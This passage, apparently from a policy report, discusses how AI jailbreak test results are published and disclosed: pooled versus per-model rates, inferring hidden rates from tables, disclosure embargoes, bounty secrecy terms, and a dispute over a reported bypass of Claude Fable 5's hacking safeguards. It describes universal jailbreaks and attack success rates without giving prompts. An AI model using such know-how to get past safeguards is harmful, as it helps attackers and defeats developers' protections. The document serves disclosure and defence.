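Child-safety experts told MLCommons that results for named systems would be valuable to organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. For instance, a hotline that knew which systems were most likely to produce such material could decide which developers to press first and what its analysts should look for. The different treatment can seem backwards at first, because child sexual exploitation is the only harm on the list whose content has no lawful use, while requests about dangerous chemicals or germs sometimes have a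 legitimate purpose. MLCommons also had experts in Europe and North America review its approach.

The difference makes sense if the question is who can use the number. Many organisations work against child sexual exploitation, and some deal with new cases every day. Few organisations outside government could do much with one system's weapons rate except choose a different supplier, and MLCommons could give that rate to governments privately. A single successful weapons attack could also kill thousands of people, so even a slight increase in its probability might outweigh considerable public benefit.

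However, an offender could use the same table to choose a system. MLCommons doesn't estimate how many would, or how much the hotlines would gain. It based its decision on specialists' advice, which is reasonable when nobody has measured either effect. It would be worth asking those organisations a year after publication what they had done with the figures.

### What pooled tables give away

Pooling doesn't always hide a weak spot. Suppose a tester gives two systems equal numbers of prompts on two types of harm. The tester publishes each system's average and each harm's average, but none of the four individual rates. A reader can still work out a range for each one:

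| | Harm A | Harm B | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0–10% | 10–20% | **10%** |
| System 2 | 0–10% | 50–60% | **30%** |
| Published average | **5%** | **35%** | 20% |

The two systems average 5% on harm A, so their rates add up to 10% and system 2's rate is at most 10%. System 2 averages 30% over the two harms, so its two rates add up to 60%. Its rate on harm B must therefore be between 50% and 60%, so readers can work out the worst weakness in the table to within ten points, even though the tester didn't publish it.

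Adding systems usually loosens these limits, because the unsafe answers could have come from more of them. MLCommons' pooled weapons rate under attack was 17.85% across eight systems. Every system could have had that rate, or one could have failed every time while the other seven averaged about 6%. The named systems' overall rates do little to narrow these possibilities. A system that gave unsafe answers 20% of the time overall could have any weapons rate from zero to 100%, depending on its other ten rates.

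Pooling does not always hide an individual system's results. If seven of the eight systems never gave an unsafe answer, the eighth would account for all the unsafe answers, and its rate for each harm would be exactly eight times the pooled rate. Testers should therefore check what readers can calculate from their tables before relying on pooling to keep something secret.

Successive releases can reveal more together than any one of them does alone. Suppose MLCommons added a ninth system to an otherwise unchanged test, and the pooled weapons rate rose to 20%. The nine rates would add up to 180%, and subtracting the earlier total of 143% would give the new system's rate, about 37%. Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish figures for overlapping groups of people. MLCommons plans to change its seeds, attacks and judges in version 1.1, which would prevent this subtraction,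 but a leaderboard that adds one model at a time to a fixed test should not publish running pooled averages of rates its operators want to hide.

An attacker doesn't need a guaranteed range. The pooled weapons rate is close to the overall rate, so someone who wants help with a weapon could reasonably try a system with a poor overall rate first. That guess may be wrong, but checking it on an open-weight model takes little effort.

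### When the model and the harm both have names

Other testers publish more. Gray Swan names each model and reports separate rates for chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's biological rate of 2.9% was twice its chemical rate, while Gemini 4 Neon's two rates were close together. FAR.AI's July ranking also gave figures for named models by domain. Artificial Analysis names models too, but combines five evaluations into one index meant to help users and decision-makers choose.

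Customers gain most when results name both the model and the type of harm. A charity that runs a chat service for teenagers needs to know how a model handles suicide and self-harm. It can't learn this from MLCommons' jailbreak results, because the model's total includes defamation and copyright, and the self-harm rate includes seven other models. The charity could learn more from MLCommons' ordinary safety benchmark, for which MLCommons publishes grades for named systems by type of harm. That benchmark involves no jailbreaks, so the charity would learn how a model responds to a distressed teenager, but not whether a teenager could trick it.

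A single average per model can also mislead customers by hiding an attack that works reliably. MLCommons found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was slightly safer under attack than without it. A few months earlier, FAR.AI had reported that low-skill attackers could break the same model at least 98% of the time in every domain it tested. The two tests covered different harms and used different judges, so either result could be partly an artefact. But they could also both be right, because MLCommons averages over eleven attacks, while real attackers choose the one that works. If one attack always succeeded and the other ten always failed, the average would be about 9%, which is below the 11.08% that the eight systems scored with no attack.

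In the 2025 version of the benchmark, Goel and colleagues found that all but one of their attack methods cut at least one system's safe-answer rate by more than 30 points, although several had little effect on average. Among five systems that could also read images, one method worked every time on one system and never on another, so a pooled result for that method would describe neither system.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) recommends publishing success rates by family of attack for every new model. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits when companies worry about such numbers, but publishing the rates would certainly expose problems like these. It would also show attackers which methods to try on which model, which is probably the most useful information in the table for anyone attacking a strong model.

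As a compromise, publishers could report each system's highest rate across attack categories without naming the category. This would show customers how the system performs against an attacker who has found its weak point, while telling attackers only that the weak point exists. The highest of several uncertain rates tends to be an overestimate, because a category can rank highest partly by chance. A tester could avoid this by using half the prompts to find the worst category and the other half to measure it. None of the publishers discussed here reports this figure, but MLCommons already has the data to calculate it.

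Naming developers in published results gives them an incentive to improve, but it also gives those with poor results a reason to object. Goel and colleagues argue that the most secure companies have little reason to keep improving if no independent test lets them prove their advantage. Pooled results don't provide that proof, and they hide how poorly the weakest companies did. In Gray Swan's November contest, 2.8% of attempts succeeded across all the models, but the rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

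A developer that expects a bad result may also try to keep its system out of the published results. MLCommons lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, as missing from one of its ordinary safety reports because their providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit the results. For the jailbreak benchmark, it gave developers 14 days' notice and let them refuse only if a licence or terms of use prohibited testing, and none refused. Full participation will be harder to get when MLCommons adds closed models, whose terms of service may forbid attacks. Publishing finer results could lead developers to withhold some of the systems that customers most need to know about.

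Naming the models helps attackers least when the models are open-weight, because attackers can measure the weapons rate on their own computers without being observed. All eight systems MLCommons tested were open-weight, so withholding their weapons rates probably does very little to protect the public. The policy may become more useful once MLCommons tests well-defended closed models.

The effect of MLCommons withholding biological break rates also depends on what others publish. If Gray Swan releases its own rates for the same models, attackers can read those, and MLCommons' decision mainly deprives customers of a second opinion.

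### Mock attacks on power plants and airports

Governments have faced similar choices about physical security. In the United States, the Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to test security at each commercial nuclear power plant at least once every three years, including through mock attacks. A trained team with simulated weapons tries to reach and "destroy" equipment that keeps the reactor safe, and the plant's guards try to stop them.

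The law also requires the NRC to report the results to Congress every year in classified and unclassified versions. The public version gives totals for the whole industry and leaves out how any particular plant's security could be defeated. For an individual plant, the public can read the cover letter of a security inspection report, which shows whether inspectors found a problem but doesn't describe it. MLCommons similarly publishes a coarse result for each named system and finer results pooled across all of them.

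Withholding a result is easier to defend when somebody is obliged to fix the problem. NRC inspectors require a plant to correct a serious weakness, or to put temporary protection in place, before they leave the site. People who live nearby don't know what the weakness was, but they know that a regulator with legal power has dealt with it. MLCommons has no such power over developers.

US airport screening is an example of an overall failure rate becoming public. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general sends undercover testers through checkpoints with banned items, and the detailed results are classified. In June 2015, ABC News reported leaked results showing that screeners had failed to stop the testers in 67 of 70 attempts, or about 96%. The leaked figure didn't reveal which airports were tested or how to get a weapon through.

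The government reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration the same day. It is less clear that the leak improved screening. The department said the Secretary of Homeland Security had already ordered changes after learning of the first findings, which would mean the private report prompted the changes and the leak led only to the reassignment. Two years later, ABC News reported that screeners had failed about 80% of the time in new tests. If that was right, neither the private report nor the leak had fixed the problem quickly.

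In November 2015 the inspector general, John Roth, told Congress something useful without giving any rates. He said the tests had covered eight airports and the results were consistent at all of them. An average was therefore a fair description, and passengers could infer that choosing another airport wouldn't help. With about nine tests per airport, a ranking would have been mostly noise in any case. An AI tester could also say how much results vary between systems, but it would often have to report large differences. In Gray Swan's contest, attacks succeeded 38 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant.

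AI differs from airport and nuclear security most clearly in how attackers learn. Someone who tests an airport's defences with a real weapon risks prison on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse an assault on a working nuclear plant. Attackers could therefore learn something from a leaked failure rate that they had no safe way to discover themselves. Jailbreakers can keep trying, so a failure rate is less useful to them.

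Withholding names does more harm in reports on AI models than in reports on airports or nuclear plants, because readers can more easily switch models. A family living beside a nuclear plant can't switch to another one after reading a bad report, and most passengers use whichever airport is nearest. A company that buys access to an AI model can often change supplier within weeks, but it can act on a bad result only if the report names the model.

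## When a bypass may be made public: fixes, embargoes and bounty terms

A tester who has decided to name a model must also decide when to publish. Publishing before the weakness is fixed may help attackers use it, but waiting leaves customers and governments uninformed. Software security has handled the same problem for decades through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and the public after a fix or a set period. The agreed period of silence is called an embargo.

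### Thirty days for a software flaw

Anthropic uses Claude to look for flaws in other people's software. From 1 January 2027 it will handle them under the timetable in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*:

1. A human researcher confirms the flaw, and Anthropic reports it to whoever maintains the software, with a suggested fix where it has one.
2. If the maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
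3. The maintainer gets 30 days to fix a critical or high-severity flaw and 45 days for any other. Anthropic may add 14 days for a maintainer who is making progress. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the target is 7 days, with a possible 7 more.
4. Anthropic announces the flaw when the patch comes out or the time runs out, whichever happens first.
5. After a patch, it generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details.

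For flaws it reports before 2027, the deadline is 90 days.

A maintainer can't keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report, because the disclosure deadline still applies. The extra wait at the end gives slower users time to install the patch. Attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw from the patch alone, as Anthropic notes in its account of Fable 5's safeguards, and a full technical description would spare them that work.

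This procedure depends on having a patch that closes the hole for everyone who installs it. Jailbreaks often don't have one.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to fix

Developers can fix conventional flaws in AI products very quickly because they can change a hosted model for every user at once. The law firm Burges Salmon says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session or impersonate the user. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

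A fix for a jailbreak may stop the reported prompt but leave its variants working. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes using CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks, to test the strongest universal jailbreak found by OpenAI's own automated search. With the blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0% at first and 0% after further work. But the 0% applies only to that jailbreak, and AISI kept finding others that got through.

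Developers can sometimes do better than this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point to methods that let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. A tester can find out which kind of fix a developer has made by trying new variants afterward, rather than just repeating the original prompt.

A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. If the first company fixes it in a week and the finder then publishes, attackers can use it on the other companies' models. The May 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks in leading models "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs."

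A stricter classifier usually blocks more harmless requests, whereas a software patch rarely stops people from doing ordinary work. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI concedes that they can also interfere with harmless use, and lets affected users retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. Blocking harmless requests gives developers a reason to loosen a classifier later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026. A jailbreak that only the stricter setting had stopped could then start working again, so a developer would need to retest its old fixes whenever it changed the setting.

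Even for an open-weight model, an embargo gives companies that run it as a service some time to add their own classifiers, but it doesn't help protect copies on private computers.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI has twice launched a model after AISI broke its hacking safeguards, and both times it said so in the system card.

AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew forbidden answers to every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI published the card on 23 April 2026.

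The next paragraph of the card covers other outside testers. The launch version blocked all of their verified high-severity hacking jailbreaks. These do not include AISI's jailbreak, though a hurried reader could easily think they do.

AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI, which strengthened the system in response. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours, and these seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By the launch on 9 July, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" AISI reported. AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

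| | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.6, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What AISI found | A universal hacking jailbreak | Universal hacking jailbreaks in every round |
| Time needed | Six hours | Often within hours |
| What OpenAI had done by launch | Updated the safeguards several times | Worked on fixes for the specific jailbreaks AISI reported |
| Independent check of the final fix | AISI tried but could not complete it | The card mentions none |
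| What the card disclosed | That the jailbreak existed, how widely it worked and that the fix was unverified | That jailbreaks kept appearing and that AISI expected more |
| What stayed private | The method | The method, and details in OpenAI's internal safeguards report |

OpenAI made a firmer claim about its other GPT-5.6 testers, four private organisations that had attacked the safeguards for over a month. It says it mitigated all their findings before launch.

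A criminal would probably need more hours than the table shows. When AISI tested GPT-5.6, it had information that real attackers don't have. It could read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and it could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

In both cases, OpenAI told the public that a universal jailbreak existed without waiting for a confirmed fix. An attacker could learn from the GPT-5.6 card that a search for a jailbreak was likely to succeed, but not where to start. Customers and governments learned that AISI had broken the hacking safeguards in every round. The card's opening omits this from its list of the six most important things to know about the model, although the list does include that OpenAI reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks.

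### When to publish the method

The best date to publish the jailbreak itself depends on how quickly attackers would find it on their own. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

Suppose that 20 criminal groups would use a jailbreak if they had it. Each has a 1% chance per day of finding it independently, and each group that has it does one unit of harm per day for as long as it works. Publishing the jailbreak gives it to all 20 groups at once. It also gives defenders one unit of benefit per day, because other developers can test for the weakness and researchers can study it. The developer will have a complete fix on day 30.

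If the finder publishes on day 0, all 20 groups use the jailbreak for 30 days and do 600 units of harm, while publication brings 30 units of benefit. If the finder waits, about five of the groups will discover the jailbreak by day 30, and the total harm will be about 80 units. The embargo prevents about 520 units of harm and gives up 30 units of benefit. Once the fix is in place, the jailbreak is useless to attackers, and the finder should publish it immediately.

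Now suppose that the fix is incomplete and leaves the method with a fraction r of its former value. Publishing on day t then adds

20 × r × e^(−0.01t)

units of harm per day, all of it from groups that hadn't yet found the method. The finder should wait until this falls to one unit, the daily benefit of publishing.

| Result of the developer's work by day 30 | r | Best date to publish the method |
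|---|---|---|
| Complete fix | 0 | Day 30 |
| Fix that variants can partly get around | 0.1 | About day 70 |
| No lasting fix | 1 | About day 300 |

In this example, an embargo is worthwhile even when no fix is coming, because the method stays dangerous for longer. The best publication date depends heavily on the rate of independent discovery. With no lasting fix, it comes forward to about day 30 if each group has a 10% daily chance of finding the method, but is more than eight years away if that chance is 0.1%.

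FAR.AI's search costs give a rough idea of that rate. Attackers would probably soon find a bypass for Grok 4.5 on their own, but a working bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would be worth keeping secret for much longer.

A deadline can also change how fast the developer works. Suppose the fix would arrive on day 90 without a deadline. Independent discovery would then cause about 610 units of harm instead of 80. A threat to publish on day 30 prevents most of that harm if it leads the developer to finish the fix in time. If the developer misses the deadline and the finder publishes anyway, all 20 groups have the method for the remaining 60 days and do 1,200 units of harm. With these numbers, and counting the benefits of earlier publication, the threat is worth making only if it works at least half the time.

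The finder could instead threaten to publish only the model's name and the fact that a serious jailbreak remains unfixed. That would still embarrass a slow developer and warn its customers, but it would help the 20 groups much less than publishing the method. Although the warning might encourage some of them to search harder, the finder can reasonably publish it long before the method.

### Finding someone to tell

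Coordinated disclosure starts with sending a report to somebody who will read it. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* therefore begins with a dedicated email address or web form. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

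Most of those 264 companies don't train leading models, so the survey is a better guide to the industry as a whole than to the few leading developers. Among those developers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had.

Google argues that bounty programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and got no acknowledgement or way to follow up. The forms were designed for complaints about a particular answer and had no field for describing a method that produces many such answers.

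SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, and attached screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that someone outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak safely. This is slightly overstated for Anthropic, whose ordinary bug bounty policy covers software flaws and excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. It isn't clear whether the company's promises about software flaws, such as a reply within three business days and protection from legal action, also apply to jailbreak reports. A researcher who had to break the usage policy to find a jailbreak would want to know that before reporting it.

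*From bugs to bypasses*, which the UK government's AISI wrote with the NCSC in September 2025, advises companies on setting up bounty and disclosure programmes for AI safeguards. It adapts existing software practice and draws partly on AISI's work as a judge in a Gray Swan contest, according to Professional Security.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the two agencies' advice. A developer should define the programme's scope so that participants know what counts as success, and should look for and deal with weaknesses itself before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example with a unique number for each. The agencies warn that sorting through reports can take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer.

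The agencies supported inviting the public to report jailbreaks but, despite the magazine's headline, did not recommend making them public. They said more research was needed on how open the programmes should be. They also did not settle how companies should cooperate on attacks that work on several models, or how to judge severity when nobody knows where a model will be used.

### What bounty participants may say

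The developers have answered the question of openness in very different ways, and Anthropic has given more than one answer.

| Programme | What it covers | Reward | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks in biology | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI's bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $50,000 | Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement |
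| Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty | Software flaws, not jailbreaks | Varies | Yes, after written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber programme | Hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |

Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* get free access to a version of the model with the latest classifiers, and can submit reports at any time. They may tell people that the programme exists and that they are in it. Without permission, they may not reveal the test questions, who else took part, or anything about the models and classifiers. They also may not disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme. Anthropic uses an internal marking scheme to decide how much a jailbreak is worth, and it can publish whatever participants submit.

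OpenAI's programme started with GPT-5.5. To win, a participant needed one prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a nondisclosure agreement, and the summary for applicants gives no end date for it. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the bounty would become a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Participants must still sign a nondisclosure agreement.

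Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty is much closer to normal practice in the software industry. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish the flaws they find, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. But it asks them not to disclose a flaw until it gives written permission, and sets no deadline for giving it. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it sets a deadline of 30 or 45 days.

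Anthropic set up the Fable 5 cyber programme later, after the US government reportedly had access to the model suspended because of its hacking abilities. The programme runs through the bug bounty platform HackerOne, doesn't pay, and covers only one kind of harm. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish it once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies.

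Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this outside pressure explains why Anthropic is so much more open about hacking than about biology. Another plausible reason is that many companies employ people who defend networks and can act on a published hacking technique, whereas few people outside governments and laboratories could use a published biology jailbreak for defence. Still, the cyber programme suggests that a developer can manage serious jailbreaks without keeping them secret permanently.

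### How long should the silence last?

The best argument for keeping a jailbreak confidential after a fix is that the fix may be incomplete. If variants still work, publishing the original gives attackers a good place to start. A developer may also want to reuse its test questions, which would be worthless once future participants had seen them. Some participants also have better access than ordinary users, so their reports can reveal how the safeguards work internally.

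Paid programmes with strict terms may also be better than none. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that without a legitimate, well-paid channel, a malicious researcher could be tempted to sell a jailbreak on the black market. They accept that publishing before a fix could cause serious harm, but they object to agreements that never expire and cover nearly everything, which they believe protect the developer's reputation more than the public.

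Permanent nondisclosure terms can also leave readers of system cards misled. If a developer published only the bounties in which nobody succeeded, the people who succeeded in the others couldn't say so publicly.

The agreements may also stop researchers from warning other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally ambiguous whether a researcher may share a jailbreak with a second developer. Anthropic's ban on disclosure "outside of the Program" seems broad enough to cover such sharing, and a researcher without a lawyer would probably stay silent.

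Some researchers decline to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that commenters on Hacker News were mostly critical of the GPT-5.5 bounty, and one said the work was exactly in their field but that signing such an agreement was a lot to ask. Online complaints are weak evidence of how many skilled testers a bounty loses. The developers know how many people they invited and how many refused to sign, and they could publish both numbers without helping attackers.

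Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four changes that developers could make immediately:

- Limit nondisclosure agreements to full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the rules for grading severity in enough detail for an expert to apply them, ideally with an independent appeal. If leaders at the company overrule the appeal, it should appear in published statistics.
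- Keep reporting channels open all year, for hacking as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Share jailbreaks and fixes regularly with other developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have an agreement to do this through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but the public can't see how much they use it.

The first proposal would help outsiders the most, but "general terms" needs a tighter definition, since even the category of attack could give attackers a useful hint. Publishing the model, the severity, the date of the report and the date of the fix would tell the public most of what it needs to know, and almost nothing an attacker could use once the fix is in place. Jailbreaks with no lasting fix are harder to handle, and Anthropic's draft severity scale allows a higher rating when no fix is likely soon. A researcher could reasonably keep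 the method of such a jailbreak secret for years and still publish the other details.

Both authors have a stake in these proposals. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, and both have had reports ignored or disputed. That gives them unusually direct knowledge of the problem, but also a reason to want testers to have more power.

### Describing a jailbreak without the prompt

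Barton-Cooper has had to make the decision himself. In September 2025, while building a tool to generate training data for AI monitors, he realised that one of its prompts could easily become a universal jailbreak. He had planned to publish the tool's code, but instead he started reporting the jailbreak to the affected companies, using personal contacts when he couldn't find an official channel.

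In 2026 he published the results without the jailbreak prompt. He had tested 23 models from seven companies on 179 harmful questions, and on the nine most vulnerable models the jailbreak produced a complete answer at least 84% of the time. He named the models and gave the jailbreak's success rate on each, including by type of harm. He also reported which parts of the prompt mattered most, but identified them only by number.

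He said he published this much partly because every technique in the prompt was already public, so a general description would give attackers little new information. He also thought the success rates could help defenders, and he wanted the public to know that leading models were still vulnerable to old methods. The finished prompt was the real danger because anyone could insert a harmful request into it, so he gave it only to the affected developers he could reach. Safety institutes and other affected developers can ask for a fuller version of the report.

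He acknowledged that naming vulnerable models could direct attackers to them. By then some developers had fixed the problem, but others had released new models without fixing it, so waiting for every developer could have meant waiting indefinitely. He also thought it was a bad sign that an independent researcher had to settle such questions alone.

A fix for one prompt may achieve little, as the Grok results show. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to break in autumn 2025. In the later tests, Grok 4.5 resisted Barton-Cooper's jailbreak prompt almost completely, although SpaceXAI had not confirmed that it had acted on the report. Yet FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5. The model would have seemed much safer than it was if judged only by its resistance to Barton-Cooper's prompt.

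### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this work. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would check the researcher's identity, grade the jailbreak on a common scale with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would give the developers a reasonable time to fix the vulnerability. After the embargo, the clearinghouse would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from a fund that the developers finance, and release statistics on how often each model was broken, how seriously, and how long the fixes took.

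Their model is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. It coordinates fixes among the affected companies and publishes advisories, and no single company can suppress a finding forever.

A clearinghouse would make it easier to reach several companies, but it would still have to choose one date for all of them. Suppose a jailbreak works on four models. Two developers fix theirs within three weeks, the third needs two months, and the fourth model is open-weight and can't be fixed. Publishing the method after three weeks would expose the third developer, but waiting until every model is fixed would mean never publishing. The clearinghouse could name the models that are still vulnerable after a fixed period and hold the method back for longer, so that the slowest developer couldn't delay the warning for everyone.

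The organisation would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which would be an obvious target for thieves. Notifying many developers and governments at once increases the chance of a leak. The organisation could reduce both risks by sending each developer only the attacks that work on its own models and deleting the full prompts once the developers had finished with them. Deleting them would make it harder to check whether an old jailbreak had started working again, so the organisation might have to leave those checks to the developers.

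In July 2026, researchers at six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process, which software researchers already use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an early step that depends on developers choosing to take part. A developer that ignores reports sent to it directly could also ignore CERT/CC, but CERT/CC would still have a dated record of the report.

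## How one reported bypass led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, when there was no agreed way to grade a jailbreak, researchers at Amazon found a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Amazon told Anthropic and then the White House, and by the following evening Anthropic had taken the model offline for all customers worldwide. Anthropic and the US government then publicly disagreed about whether the bypass was dangerous or trivial.

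### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Anthropic had warned for months that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release. The case for selling Fable 5 therefore depended on its safeguards. Anthropic reported that over 1,000 hours of bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

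The first public challenge came almost at once, when a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model and posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) instead treated the restriction on cyberattacks as broken. Screenshots can't settle the question, because non-specialists can't easily tell a useful answer from one that is merely alarming.

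The Amazon report was a separate matter. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what its researchers had found. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

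That version comes from people familiar with Amazon. The contact sounds less accidental in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), where Amazon called officials to share its report and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source, quoted by Politico, who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

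The accounts of Friday 12 June differ too. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

The formal order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

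Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after CAISI reviewed the safeguards, Tom's Hardware reported. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after about 18 days offline.

### Dangerous or routine?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the order, called the bypass narrow. Anthropic said that the demonstration it had seen identified a small number of minor, previously known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The first statement left that out, although Anthropic had by then read what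 it believed was the report behind the order.

The omission matters less if Anthropic is right that the demonstration was easy to produce. Every model it tested could produce the same one, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Even so, anyone who relied on the first statement did not fully know what the two sides disagreed about.

The people who thought the bypass was serious have never publicly explained why, and the government has published no technical account. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a "highly credible" partner of both sides had identified the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share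 the details.

Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks.

The best outside evidence is *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* by Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic sent her the Amazon report, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. She concluded that Fable 5 had done what defenders ask of AI models every day, and that turning its output into test scripts had taken several manual steps.

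Her reading supports Anthropic, though Anthropic chose her. About 100 security professionals also signed an open letter against the controls. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that they argued Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and building exploits. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the report. Their letter is good evidence of what AI models in general can do, but weak evidence about this bypass.

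| Claim | Who made it | Support from anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| The method exposed software flaws and once produced exploit code | Anthropic, from Amazon's report | Moussouris describes requests to fix flawed code and test scripts built partly by hand, but no exploit code |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic, from its own tests | Moussouris and the letter agree in general, without publishing a rerun |
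| The new classifier blocks the method over 99% of the time | Anthropic | None published |
| CAISI found the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic | Tom's Hardware reports the review, but CAISI's verdict comes from Anthropic |
| The bypass threatened national security | Unnamed officials | No published evidence |
| Anthropic refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | Sacks | An official told Axios that efforts to get the model pulled had failed |

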